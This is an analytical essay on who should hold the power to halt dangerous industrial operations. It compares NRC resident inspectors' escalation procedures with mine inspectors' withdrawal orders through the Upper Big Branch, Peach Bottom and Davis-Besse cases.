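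In 1997 GAO reported that several current and former inspectors said they could not easily tell a safe plant from an unsafe one, and that the guidance on when to shut a plant down did not cover every situation. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, a critique of the NRC, quotes the passage. If inspectors were that unsure, it seems unwise to let one of them close a plant alone. But the officials above them had the same reports and incomplete guidance, so passing the decision up would have reduced the doubt less than it might seem.

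A resident inspector may also become too lenient. GAO worried in 1979 that a resident who knew most of the staff by first name might come to feel part of the plant's organisation and defend it against outsiders. An official in a regional office is less prone to this, so escalation guards against an inspector who is too lenient as well as one who acts too quickly. Escalation doesn't help, though, if the resident has stopped seeing problems and so doesn't report them.

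The manual is quite specific about what a resident may do. Besides the duty to warn, it covers these situations:

| Situation | The inspector may or must | The inspector may not |
|---|---|---|
| An issue outside the inspector's own expertise | Decide whether it poses an immediate threat to health or safety, and if so notify the plant's management at once | Pursue it further without agreement from a supervisor and the regional manager for that subject |
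| Managers ask for observations too minor for the report | Give them, with examples, and comment on whether the plant's actions meet NRC requirements | Express an expectation that managers take specific actions, or advise on draft documents and work in progress |
| A manager makes a spoken promise | Report it accurately | Treat it as a commitment, which has to be in the owner's written correspondence |
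| The plant strongly disputes a finding | Inform regional management | Let the closing meeting turn into a technical debate |
| The plant has an urgent safety problem and needs outside help | Refer it to the equipment's manufacturer, or to consultants once NRC management approves | Recommend a consultant on his or her own authority |

The rule against expressing an expectation is the sharpest contrast with mining. An MSHA inspector tells the operator who must leave and from where, while a resident inspector discussing a plant manager's plans can say only whether they comply. The NRC wants the owner to work out what to do, partly because an owner who follows an inspector's advice can blame the inspector when it fails. The rule applies to informal feedback that managers request, so it doesn't override the duty to warn.

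### From the plant floor to an order

Suppose a resident thinks that an emergency cooling pump sounds wrong and would fail in an accident, and the shift manager disagrees. The resident raises the concern with the plant's senior managers and telephones the branch chief, the resident's supervisor in the regional office. A branch usually handles three or four sites, according to the NRC web page *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector*. One branch in the north-eastern region has Nine Mile Point, FitzPatrick and Ginna. The branch chief can bring in regional specialists on pumps or on risk, or ask engineers at headquarters for help.

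If a question would take a headquarters engineer more than a few hours, that engineer's branch chief must approve the work. More than 16 hours of direct support for an inspection needs approval from a division director at each end. Nobody would wait for these approvals in an emergency, but many hazards don't look like emergencies at first. A resident with a vague worry about a pump has to persuade several busy people to spend time on it.

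The regional administrator ranks above the branch chief and the division director. The four regional administrators used to report to the Deputy Executive Director for Reactors, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026). In the 2026 reorganisation, the agency placed them under a new Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector but left routine oversight decisions to the regions, as another NRC page explains. After an event at a plant, analysts estimate how likely it was to have led to core damage. A regional administrator can then send a special team, and the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top staff official, can send a larger one.

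If the region decides that a reactor should stop or stay shut down, it can first seek the owner's agreement. A confirmatory action letter records what the owner has agreed to do, such as keeping the reactor off until it has replaced the pump and NRC staff have examined the repair. The letter is not an order, but an owner who breaks the agreement can expect one. The letter is also public, which puts some pressure on the owner to comply.

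The order is issued under section 2.202 of the NRC's regulations. Like a mine inspector's withdrawal order, it can be based on a hazardous condition even if there has been no violation. The official who issues it can make it take effect immediately if "the public health, safety, or interest so requires", and must state the reasons. Under the 2025 directive, the director of the reactor office can use such orders to impose requirements on a plant or to modify, suspend or revoke its licence. Some of that authority may since have moved to the new inspection office. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that the agency proposed a broad rewrite of its licensing and oversight rules in September, so more changes may follow.

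A resident's one way to bypass superiors who won't act is to go directly to the commissioners. Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980, which CustomsMobile reprints, lets any NRC employee approach one or all of them when they believe that nobody is properly addressing a critical safety problem. The plan also gives the Chairman emergency authority, which includes issuing orders and which the Chairman can delegate to the staff.

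The NRC seems to have sent these decisions upward by choice. Congress wrote the mine inspector's duty into the statute, but the Atomic Energy Act generally lets the Commission delegate its functions, with a list of exceptions. The Commission could probably let regional administrators, or even resident inspectors, order a halt in defined circumstances without a new law.

Sending findings upward can help catch the same defect at other reactors, a benefit that a mine order rarely offers. Lochbaum (2013) gave two examples in *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists. At Oconee in South Carolina, NRC inspectors found that a problem the owner had identified on one reactor also affected the other two. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, their questions led to the recall of a defective part from other plants around the country. An inspector who only shut down the reactor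 in front of him might have left the others running with the same defect.

### Shutdowns that need no order

The inspector's lack of power to stop a reactor is less alarming because the fastest dangers trigger an automatic shutdown. Instruments track quantities such as the reactor's power and coolant pressure through several independent channels, and if enough channels pass a set limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down. In the most common American design, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods in within two or three seconds, well before an inspector could give an order.

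Technical specifications deal with slower problems, such as broken safety equipment. Suppose the diesel generator described earlier fails at 8 a.m. on a Monday. The owner has 72 hours to repair it, and has other duties in the meantime. Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, the owner must check within one hour that the outside power lines are available, repeat that check every eight hours, and establish within 24 hours that the other diesel doesn't have the same fault. If the repair isn't done by Thursday morning, the reactor must be cold by 8 p.m. on Friday. If the second diesel breaks down while the first is still out, the owner has only two hours to restore one of them before the time limit for shutting down starts to run. For combinations of failures that the specifications don't otherwise address, a general rule gives the owner an hour to begin shutting down.

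The deadlines also give the operators time to stop in an orderly way, which answers much of the worry about shutdown risk. Engineers set them in advance, without a plant manager arguing with them. No inspector's order could be as predictable, and an inspector who allowed three days to repair a diesel generator would probably be accused of weakness.

The 2005 case of the suspect cooling valves, mentioned earlier, followed part of this sequence. According to the NRC event log, the owner had begun a shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications, and at 12:17 a.m. on 21 September the operators started back towards full power. The valves turned out to be sound, so the power reduction was unnecessary, but safety rules should err on the side of caution.

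The process depends on somebody admitting that the equipment is broken. Lochbaum pointed out that a clearly failed part is an easy case, because the specifications state how long the reactor may run. The harder cases are those where something is not as it should be but has not clearly failed. He compared two of them. In one, the owner has missed a six-monthly test that it can't do with the reactor running, but the equipment has always passed with plenty of margin, so it is reasonable to keep running. In the other, something has impaired the cooling for a diesel generator's room, and workers test it in January, when it is 18°F outside and the machinery in the room is off. Passing by a degree or two then shows very little about whether the cooling would be enough on a hot day with the diesel running, so the reactor should probably stop.

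The owner makes these judgements first, and NRC inspectors review them. If a resident convinces the shift manager that a pump can't do its job, the reactor must shut down by a set deadline unless someone fixes the pump. In practice this may be the most useful power a resident has, but it depends on persuasion. If the owner insists the pump is fine and the resident can't prove otherwise, the disagreement goes up the chain while the reactor keeps running.

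### Oral orders for an imminent attack

The NRC has shortened the chain of decisions for one kind of danger. After the attacks of September 2001, it needed to plan for a hijacked airliner approaching a reactor, when an official who had to find a director, draft an order and get it signed would be too late. The military's North American air defence command agreed to alert the agency quickly to suspect aircraft near a plant, and the NRC required owners to write procedures for an imminent attack.

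Reyes (2005), then the Executive Director for Operations, proposed a remedy to the commissioners that October in *Delegation of Authority for Imminent Security Threats to NRC Licensees*. He and the directors of the reactor and nuclear materials offices could already issue orders. He wanted to extend that authority to two deputy executive directors and to the director and deputy director of the office for security and incident response. Any of them would be able to act alone, giving an immediately effective order by telephone and writing it up within a reasonable time. Reyes expected the decision to fall to whichever executive knew most about the threat, and he acknowledged that this departed from the traditional chain of command.

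The executive could use this power only when an imminent security threat called for urgent action, and could order a plant only to carry out its existing procedures for limiting the release of radiation. That restriction addresses the worry about an outsider meddling with a reactor, because the executive would decide only when to start procedures that owners were already training their operators to use.

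The commissioners approved the plan that December and tightened it. Under *Staff Requirements*, the memorandum recording their decision (Vietti-Cook, 2005), the named executives could not delegate the power, and nobody filling one of the posts temporarily could use it. The power was for cases with too little time to invoke the Chairman's emergency powers, and it was suspended for as long as the Chairman was using those powers. The Chairman and the other commissioners had to be told of any order immediately.

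The commissioners also required the staff to make sure that the duty officer at headquarters always knew of at least one of these executives who could be reached at once, and to test the communications regularly, evidently because sending decisions upward works only if someone is available to make them. The 2025 directive still allows the director of the reactor office to issue such orders and forbids the director to delegate that authority.

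The NRC thus accepted that some dangers leave no time for discussion, but it still kept the decision at headquarters. That makes sense for a hijacked aircraft, because the military warns headquarters and the resident would probably be among the last to hear. If the power should go to whoever gets the information first, the mine inspector should have it when the danger is gas in a roof. The same reasoning would favour the resident if the first sign of trouble were on the plant floor, but the 2005 delegation covers only security threats.

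## The case that authority is not the weak point: Upper Big Branch

Sceptics argue that stop-work power depends on the inspector finding the danger and the company keeping it fixed, but arguments about who should hold the power usually start after the danger has been found. An inspector who can clear a mine on the spot is no help if the company has hidden the danger or he walks past it. If he does find it and orders people out, the company can fix that one fault, get the order lifted the same day and let the fault come back a week later.

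The main evidence is Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in Raleigh County, West Virginia, which Massey Energy ran through a subsidiary, Performance Coal Company. Between January 2009 and 5 April 2010, federal inspectors issued 63 orders there that took people out of some part of the mine or restricted work in it. On 5 April an explosion killed 29 miners, the most deaths in an American coal mine accident in nearly 40 years.

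### From a hot cutting bit to a dust explosion

The northern part of the mine had a longwall, a coal face roughly a thousand feet long. A machine called a shearer runs back and forth along the face, cutting the coal. Fresh air flows along the face and leaves through a passage at the far end, called the tailgate, carrying off methane and fine coal dust. The company had started cutting this face in September 2009.

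MSHA (2012) summarised its accident investigators' conclusions in a review of its own conduct at the mine. Shortly after 3 p.m. the shearer was cutting at the tailgate end, where methane had collected. Some of its bits were worn, and the drum on that side lacked seven of the water sprays that help prevent sparks and heat. The bits most likely struck rock and lit a little of the gas. The flame then reached a larger pocket of methane nearby, which exploded.

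A gas explosion of that size might have stayed in one part of the mine, but the blast threw coal dust into the air and the flame lit it. Burning dust makes more wind, which lifts more dust ahead of the flame, so a dust explosion can keep travelling as long as there is fuel. Rock dust, usually powdered limestone, prevents this because it rises with the coal dust and absorbs heat. The investigators found too little rock dust and too much coal dust throughout the area the explosion crossed.

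An MSHA inspector was underground that day, beginning the mine's next quarterly inspection. He was in a section about four miles from the longwall and left before the explosion.

### What inspectors had already ordered

MSHA had inspected the mine heavily. In the 18 months before the explosion, its staff spent 2,682 hours there, by MSHA's count. They found 684 violations, and the agency proposed more than $1.3 million in fines. In the last five weeks they logged 29 inspection days, 16 of them in areas that the explosion later reached.

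The number of withdrawal orders rose steeply in 2009:

| Year | Unwarrantable failure | Failure to correct | Untrained miner | Imminent danger | After an accident | All citations and orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 173 |
| 2007 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 271 |
| 2008 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 197 |
| 2009 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 517 |
| 2010, to 5 April | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

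Inspectors at Upper Big Branch issued only one imminent danger order in the 15 months before the explosion. Most of their other orders were meant to punish carelessness and were for unwarrantable failures, which by definition fall short of imminent danger. So the inspectors hardly used the emergency power that most clearly separates a mine inspector from a resident inspector at a reactor.

A Justice Department table lists 59 unwarrantable failure orders at Upper Big Branch from 1 January 2008 to 9 April 2010, and MSHA's yearly figures for that period add up to the same total. The table lists none at eleven other underground coal mines that each produced at least two and a half times as much coal. The Alabama mine where Larry McDonald found gas in a roof cavity received three such orders over the same period, though its miners worked nearly four times as many hours.

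The comparison is a little unfair because the table leaves out any large mine with ten or more orders. It shows that many bigger mines did far better than Upper Big Branch, but not that Upper Big Branch had the worst record in the country. MSHA's own comparison doesn't have this problem. In the six months before the explosion, inspectors found 1.38 unwarrantable failures per 100 hours at Upper Big Branch, against an average of 0.15 at the country's other active longwall mines. The other longwall mines in the same MSHA district also averaged 0.15, so unusually strict local inspectors can't explain the gap.

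### Why the mine kept reopening

MSHA could not permanently close a mine, however bad its record. According to the agency's *Briefing by Department of Labor, Mine Safety and Health Administration on Disaster* (2010), prepared for the President that April, MSHA could stop mining only in the area where a hazard existed, and only until the operator fixed the violation. That is sensible for a single hazard, because the operator can resume work as soon as it fixes the fault and so has a reason to hurry. It works badly against a company that treats a few lost shifts as an ordinary cost.

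The longwall itself is the best example. On 9 March 2010, MSHA ventilation specialists and inspectors entered all three northern sections at the same time because the district's ventilation supervisor was worried about the airflow. One specialist found that the company had built a solid wall where its approved plan called for an adjustable opening, and that the wall kept fresh air out of the longwall's tailgate. The specialist issued an unwarrantable failure order, which stopped the longwall.

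Two days later the company submitted a change to its ventilation plan, the district approved it the same day, and cutting resumed. On 16 March the supervisor complained to Massey's corporate officials that the mine's managers were not addressing ventilation problems. The longwall had been running again for 25 days when the methane ignited.

According to MSHA, the fault that closed the longwall in March was not among those that contributed to the explosion. As the law intended, the order stopped production at the most dangerous place in the mine until the company corrected that one fault, but it did not address the coal dust in the same area. Over the 18 months, inspectors cited the company 55 times for breaking its ventilation plan, and 14 of those were withdrawal orders.

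Inspectors sometimes made their orders narrower than they had to. In one case the company had failed to check the air at two points in an old part of the mine, where the inspector noted that methane could build up and ignite. His order covered only those two points. MSHA's internal review team thought he should have cleared every area that an explosion could have affected. The team also criticised inspectors for giving the company more time. Inspectors extended the deadlines for 49 citations, and in 45 of those cases they either recorded no good reason or allowed too long. They extended five deadlines because an inspector was injured.

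### What inspectors missed

The members of the review team were MSHA employees from outside District 4, the office that covered southern West Virginia. They interviewed 87 colleagues and one former employee. Some of the failures they found were easy to see.

Since December 2009 the company's approved plan had required extra roof supports in the longwall's tailgate. MSHA staff inspected that passage four times between then and the explosion, and none noticed that the supports were missing. They also skipped some part of the mine in each of the six quarterly inspections. At first they skipped miles of air passages. By the last inspection they skipped only a few isolated areas, but some of these were in the path of the explosion.

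The failure on dust was more serious. Inspectors test dust by sending samples to a laboratory, which measures how much of it can't burn. They had sampled only about two-thirds of the area that the explosion crossed. In September 2008 an inspector recorded every sampling point in one stretch of the future tailgate as too wet to test, and did not note exactly where they were. The next inspector started further along. That left 2,700 feet of passage unsampled, and by April 2010 the longwall had reached the middle of it.

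The samples that inspectors did take should have raised concern. In fiscal year 2005, 90% of those from Upper Big Branch met the standard, but only 39% did in the first half of fiscal 2010, while results in the rest of the country were improving. MSHA held all these results in a database, but nobody had set up a report to alert managers when a mine's results were getting worse. Inspectors cited the mine eight times for inadequate rock dust in the 18 months before the explosion. For four of the eight violations, they judged that any injury would cause no lost work days and would affect one person. The company paid $100 each for two of them.

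In the official books where they had to record hazards, the company's own examiners also noted hundreds of times over the last four months that conveyor belts needed cleaning or rock dust, with no record that anyone had done the work. MSHA inspected the belts 25 times in that period. Examiners had reported such hazards just before 19 of those inspections, but inspectors cited violations in only six of the 19. When one inspector did cite coal piled along the longwall belt, he estimated that it had been there for three shifts, although examiners had been reporting for eleven shifts that the belt needed attention.

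MSHA lost track of a known ventilation risk at the mine. In 2004 methane had poured in through cracks in the floor, and MSHA engineers had recommended ways to cope if it happened again. The MSHA district, then run by temporary managers, never made the company add these measures to its ventilation plan. When the company submitted a new plan in 2009 that didn't address the risk, the officials who knew about the episode had moved on, and the reviewers' files didn't contain the engineers' reports.

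Inexperience explains some of this. MSHA had lost many inspectors to budget cuts, and hired replacements after a series of fatal accidents in 2006. All but one of the lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch were among these replacements. When they started their inspections, they had been with the agency for an average of 30 months, including training, and one had been there for only 13. New inspectors take about two years to qualify fully. Trainees sometimes inspected parts of the mine alone, against the rules. Inspectors were also meant to follow more than 4,500 pages of instructions. Several still sampled dust by a procedure that MSHA had replaced in 2008, because older colleagues had taught it to them.

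Supervisors could have caught many of these errors but often didn't. The field office rotated people through the supervisor's job, some of them without training, and inspectors said their supervisors rarely asked them to correct their notes. Ventilation and roof control specialists spent their time helping to finish the compulsory quarterly inspections. The district also lacked the staff for six warranted investigations into whether mine managers had knowingly broken the rules. It never sent headquarters eight violations that met the criteria for review as "flagrant", a category that carries fines of up to $220,000.

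Some dangers appeared too late for inspectors to catch. On 23 March an inspector counted all 109 water sprays on the shearer and measured good water pressure. The sprays must have gone missing in the 13 days between then and the explosion, so even an inspector with unlimited authority would have had no reason to stop work over them on 23 March.

### Advance warning and intimidation

Section 103(a) of the Mine Act prohibits advance notice of inspections, and giving it is a crime. At Upper Big Branch, advance notice was routine. A former guard, who later worked for MSHA, told the review team that he had instructions to announce every visitor over the mine telephone. When the visitors were inspectors, he waited until they had passed through the gate before announcing them.

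Inspectors then had to travel underground to reach a working section, which gave the foremen time to prepare. Crews fixed what they could, spread rock dust along the inspector's route, and redirected air from other parts of the mine to the section he was heading for. If they couldn't correct a hazard in time, the foreman briefly shut the section down, so the inspector saw an idle section and no violation that could justify a longer shutdown.

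Managers also recorded hazards in internal production reports that MSHA did not see, and intimidated miners who might have reported problems. The company failed to report many injuries. When MSHA corrected the figures after the explosion, the mine's rate of injuries that led to lost working time rose by 89% for 2008 and 76% for 2009.

Several inspectors suspected that guards were giving warnings, and two had heard them do it. One heard someone announce "MSHA on property" over the radio. He and a specialist told a guard that this was not allowed, and the specialist informed supervisors, but nobody issued a citation. Enforcement in District 4 was much the same as elsewhere. In the five years before the explosion, MSHA cited operators for advance notice only eleven times nationwide, and in as many as ten of those cases an inspector had explicitly told the operator beforehand not to give notice.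 MSHA policy gave inspectors no guidance on what counted as a violation by an operator.

Prosecutors also brought criminal cases. A jury convicted the mine's security chief, Hughie Elbert Stover, in 2011 of lying to investigators and trying to destroy evidence, and he received a three-year sentence. Gary May, a former superintendent, pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2012 and received 21 months. In December 2015 a jury convicted Don Blankenship, Massey's former chief executive, of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, but acquitted him of more serious charges. The judge gave him the maximum sentence of a year in prison and fined him $250,000.

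The problem of advance warning is one of the better arguments for stationing inspectors permanently at a site, because a guard can't usefully announce the arrival of someone who has an office there. But a resident inspector can be in only one part of a large site at a time, and staff can still phone people elsewhere to say where the inspector is.

### The power meant for repeat offenders

Congress added the pattern of violations power in 1977 for operators that keep repeating violations. It covers only "significant and substantial" violations, meaning those reasonably likely to lead to a serious injury or illness. Once MSHA notifies a mine that it has a pattern of these, an inspector who finds another within 90 days must order people out of the affected part of the mine, rather than only issue a citation. After that, each new significant and substantial violation brings another order until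 an inspection of the whole mine finds none.

MSHA weakened this power through its own rules. It would first send the operator a letter warning of a potential pattern, and the operator could avoid a pattern finding by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30% or bringing it below the industry average. MSHA also counted only violations that the operator could no longer contest, so an operator could delay a finding by contesting its citations. The average contested case took more than 500 days because the review commission had a backlog of about 16,000 cases. MSHA told the President that Upper Big Branch had contested 97% of its serious citations in 2007.

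The mine received a warning letter in December 2007. Its rate of serious violations over the previous two years was 11.6 per 100 inspection hours, against 6.19 for all underground coal mines. In the first three months of 2008 the rate fell 51%, to 5.7, and MSHA took no further action. The warning may have led the company to improve the mine, or to hide its violations better. The drop didn't last, and in 2009 inspectors issued more than two and a half times as many citations and orders as in 2008.

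The mine should have received a second warning in the autumn of 2009, but MSHA's computer program left out eight citations, so the mine did not appear on the list. The head of the agency's assessments office discovered the mistake a week after the explosion. The mistake may have made little difference, because the mine cut its serious violations by more than 30% in late 2009 without any letter, which would have been enough to escape under the rules. Inspectors then issued 122 citations and orders between January and March 2010, up from 75 in the previous three months.

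The Labor Department's inspector general audited the process and reported in September 2010 that MSHA had never successfully used the power since Congress created it 33 years earlier. The agency had put one mine into pattern status before the explosion, but it had to withdraw the notice when the operator got one of the violations behind it overturned. The inspector general identified nine deficiencies and also reported that MSHA had limited the number of mines it would monitor for a potential pattern.

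MSHA fixed the computer program and made it harder for mines to escape a pattern notice. In April 2011 it issued notices to two coal mining operations, the first subject to the full effect of the power. A new rule in January 2013 abolished the warning letter and let MSHA count citations that an operator was still contesting. MSHA must now review every mine's record at least once a year. An operator that wants to avoid a notice can submit a programme of corrections for MSHA to consider.

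These changes probably made the power a stronger threat, though the early evidence is weak. MSHA reported that mines sent warning letters in 2010 later had considerably fewer violations and injuries. But MSHA had picked those mines when their records were at their worst, so some would have improved anyway.

The history of this power both supports and weakens the sceptical position. Inspectors at Upper Big Branch had ample authority over individual hazards, but MSHA had limited its own authority over a mine that was dangerous in many places at once, so the failure was partly one of authority. The agency had also not used its right to ask a federal court for an injunction against a pattern of violations. It first sought one in November 2010, against another Massey mine, in Kentucky.

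A single inspector was also badly placed to use the pattern power, because it depends on two years of records from dozens of inspections, which someone in an office has to add up. No inspector could have noticed the decline in rock dust results from one visit, either. On this point Upper Big Branch supports the nuclear arrangement of sending findings upward, although MSHA's district office and headquarters had the findings and failed to act on them.

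### Could better enforcement have prevented the explosion?

MSHA's review team found no evidence that the actions of the agency's employees, or inadequate standards and policies, had caused the explosion. The blame lay with Massey, which had broken basic safety rules and hidden the violations. Whether someone else could have prevented the explosion is a separate question. Labor Secretary Hilda Solis had asked the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does the federal government's mining safety research, to pick outside experts to check the review.

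In *An Independent Panel Assessment of an Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), the Independent Assessment Panel accepted that Massey was responsible but thought that MSHA had understated its own part. The panel's four members, who included an explosion researcher and a law professor, set aside everything the company could have hidden and asked whether inspectors could have broken the chain of events at each of its three steps.

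- **The spark.** The panel thought inspectors could not have prevented it. Cutting bits and sprays wear out quickly, and a shearer that passes an inspection can be defective soon afterwards.
- **The gas.** A roof fall in the tailgate had cut the airflow and let methane collect. The missing supports would most likely have prevented the fall, and inspectors had four chances to notice that they weren't there.
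- **The dust.** If inspectors had taken proper action over the previous months, the company would have had to make the dust safe or MSHA would have idled the mine. A gas explosion would then have lacked the fuel to spread.

The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have lessened the chances of the explosion, and "possibly could have prevented" it. The argument is stronger for dust than for gas. The company could spread rock dust ahead of an inspector along one route, but it couldn't do so in an hour across miles of passages. The argument about gas depends on more steps, since the supports had to hold the roof and the air had to clear the methane. The panel was also slightly inconsistent about the roof fall. In its summary it called a fall "unlikely" if inspectors had done their job, but in the body of its report it called one only "less likely". It was reinterpreting MSHA's evidence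 and had not done its own investigation of the mine.

According to WGBH's *Mine Safety Agency Could Have Prevented Deadly Disaster* (2012), MSHA's head, Joe Main, responded to the finding with a statement that addressed none of the failures and repeated the point about Massey's deception. The agency's own reviewers had been franker, admitting that some of the violations behind the explosion had probably existed when inspectors last visited, and that inspectors had either failed to recognise them or not gone to the right place.

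The panel's view supports the claim that the inspectors' main failure at Upper Big Branch was not noticing problems, but it doesn't show that their power to halt work was unimportant. The panel's argument about dust assumes that MSHA could have idled the mine if the company refused to clean up the dust. Without that power, an inspector who found the dust could have done little more than write another citation, and the company had shown that it would tolerate citations.

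It is also hard to tell how typical the case is. MSHA compared its findings with five earlier reviews of fatal mine accidents between 2001 and 2007. All five had found incomplete inspections, poor supervision and a failure to notice when operators departed from their approved plans, so the failures at Upper Big Branch were not unique. But MSHA's policy requires such a review only after an accident that kills three or more people, though the agency's head can order one in other cases. If an inspector orders miners out and no explosion follows, there is normally no review. A set of disasters will therefore contain many cases in which the inspector's power didn't help, even if it usually does.

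The Independent Assessment Panel doubted that more training would solve the problem. An inspector may have to check several hundred items in one inspection, and each disaster adds to the list. The panel suspected that inexperienced inspectors concentrate on violations that are easy to see and neglect more important ones that take longer to find. It suggested that MSHA reconsider the requirement to inspect every underground mine each quarter and make operators collect more of the safety data themselves.

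MSHA refused to give up the quarterly inspections. In its 2013 reply, *Action Undertaken to Address An Independent Panel Assessment of an Internal Review*, it argued that frequent visits were central to the law and that cutting them could reverse decades of progress. It preferred to add surprise "impact inspections", in which a team arrives at a mine with a bad record and leaves little time for anyone to warn that inspectors are coming. By the end of 2011 it had carried out 387 impact inspections and found almost 7,700 violations. MSHA says that by the end of 2013 it had addressed all of its internal review's recommendations.

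One of the changes addressed the delay in finding out that dust is dangerous. A methane detector gives an inspector a reading in seconds, so he can order people out immediately. At Upper Big Branch, an average of a month passed between taking a dust sample and citing the company for it, mostly because the laboratory was slow. During that month the inspector had the power to clear the area but no test result to justify using it. In January 2013 MSHA began encouraging operators to use a meter, developed through NIOSH research, that can quickly assess whether coal dust is explosive. MSHA also now requires at least 80% of the dust throughout an underground coal mine to be material that can't burn, up from 65% in many passages.

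## Whether the danger can wait for a senior decision: Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Methane in a mine's roof cavity can explode before an inspector can phone a senior official. Reactor dangers that don't trigger an automatic shutdown usually take days, months or years to do harm, and the case for escalation depends on this difference. If the harm is slow, taking a few days to consult specialists and senior officials adds little risk. It should also improve the decision, because they can look at other plants, question witnesses and work out what a shutdown would involve.

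Supporters of the on-the-spot order expect the owner to use those days to talk to the senior officials too, about lost revenue, contractors' schedules and the region's electricity supply. They expect some of these arguments to persuade an official who is responsible for more than safety at one plant, so a correct finding may never become an order. Both predictions can be true, and the NRC's history contains a well-documented case for each.

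### Seven days at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, had two working reactors in 1987. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency's regional office received information on 24 March that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. On 31 March the NRC ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling.

In the intervening week, the region kept inspectors in the control room almost continuously from 25 March, borrowing some from another plant. An NRC investigator, Richard Matakas, interviewed people through the weekend and took the results to the regional administrator, Thomas Murley. Victor Stello, then the Executive Director for Operations, signed the order and credited those interviews with establishing an immediate safety concern (Stello 1987, *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom*).

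The agency concluded that control room staff, including shift supervisors, had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, mostly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that some had played video games or read unrelated material, and that staff had at times left the control room area unattended. The shift managers either knew and tolerated it or should have known. This pattern made the case for a shutdown much stronger than one sleeping operator would have, and nobody could have discovered it in a single visit.

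The week's delay was fairly safe, because operators were unlikely to sleep with a federal inspector sitting beside them. However, an internal NRC investigation found that both inspectors on the night of 29 March had left the control room for 27 minutes. Several operators also said that one inspector had struggled to stay awake. He denied sleeping, and the investigators did not substantiate the allegation, but the episode supports the agency's earlier warning that watching a control room involves long stretches with little to do.

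The resident inspectors had not uncovered the problem, although Peach Bottom had three of them full-time when most two-reactor sites had two. The NRC had fined the owner three times in 1983 and 1984, and another $200,000 in June 1986, for errors that included a pattern of inattention to detail. Murley described the staffing and fines to Maryland's members of Congress in February 1988, in a briefing filed with Gutierrez's *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (1987).

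An NRC inspector had also found an operator apparently asleep on a night shift in June 1985. His eyes were closed and his head was tilted back, but he said he had been pretending, to fool the inspector. The NRC held an enforcement conference, and the matter ended with personnel action. Resident inspectors probably missed the later sleeping because it happened mostly at night and operators could sit up when they heard an inspector coming.

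Senior officials were willing to make a costly decision. The company had to replace the entire chain of operations managers, and the commissioners didn't allow a restart until 1989. By then the count of operators who had slept or neglected their duties had reached 33, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989). The shutdown order was the only enforcement order the agency issued to shut down an operating plant in its first 28 years, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

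Sending decisions upward should also make them more consistent, but Peach Bottom is a weaker example of this. Twenty years later, security guards slept on duty at the same plant, and the NRC reacted much more mildly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* found no apparent reason for the difference, though an obvious one is that guards don't operate the reactor.

### The draft order at Davis-Besse

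Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. A steel lid about six inches thick closes the vessel that holds its fuel. Passing through the lid are 69 tubes called nozzles, most of which carry the mechanisms that move the control rods. A crack along the length of a nozzle leaks, but staff would ordinarily find it long before it became dangerous. A crack around a nozzle could cut right through it, and the pressure inside the vessel would then shoot the nozzle out and let cooling water escape through the hole. In early 2001 engineers at the Oconee plant found cracks that ran nearly halfway around two nozzles.

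That August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of every reactor of this general type. In it, the agency asked the owners of the 12 reactors most prone to cracking to shut down and inspect the nozzles by 31 December, or explain why they could safely wait. Brian Sheron, of the agency's reactor office, stressed in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that this was not a regulatory requirement. By mid-November the owners of ten of the 12 had inspected or agreed to, and the owner of another had negotiated 19 extra days. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

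Samuel Collins, the director of the reactor office, had the authority to order a shutdown, and his staff drafted the order while they continued talking to the company. On 21 November he told the Executive Director that he intended to issue it (Collins, 2001, *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*). The order would take effect immediately and require the reactor to shut down by 31 December and stay off until its owner had inspected the nozzles.

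The evidence was good but indirect. The same manufacturer had designed six other reactors, and all six had cracked, leaking nozzles. Three had cracks running around a nozzle. FirstEnergy relied on its own earlier camera inspections, but those covered only 65 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000, because deposits of boric acid, a chemical in the cooling water, hid the rest. Four nozzles had never been inspected.

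The technical specifications should have made an order unnecessary, because they require a shutdown for any leak through the vessel or its nozzles. Collins wrote that it was "highly probable" that Davis-Besse already had one. But the leaks at Oconee had amounted to less than a gallon a year, far too little for a plant's instruments to detect. The rule could not take effect until somebody found the leak, which required shutting down the reactor.

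Steven Long, a risk analyst in Collins's office, told the commissioners in Long (2003), *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, that a manager had called for a show of hands on whether to issue the order. The managers were against it and the technical reviewers were for it, and the managers outnumbered the reviewers in the room. Everyone then agreed on a narrower point, that the reactor was unlikely to eject a nozzle before 16 February. On 29 November, eight days after his memo, Collins accepted 16 February as the shutdown date. FirstEnergy promised some precautions in the meantime, such as an extra operator in the control room.

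The company shut the reactor down on time. In early March 2002 its workers found three cracked nozzles, as the NRC's staff had expected. They also found an unexpected cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid, where boric acid from a leaking nozzle had eaten through the full thickness of the lid's carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the pressure there, and it had bulged and showed signs of cracking.

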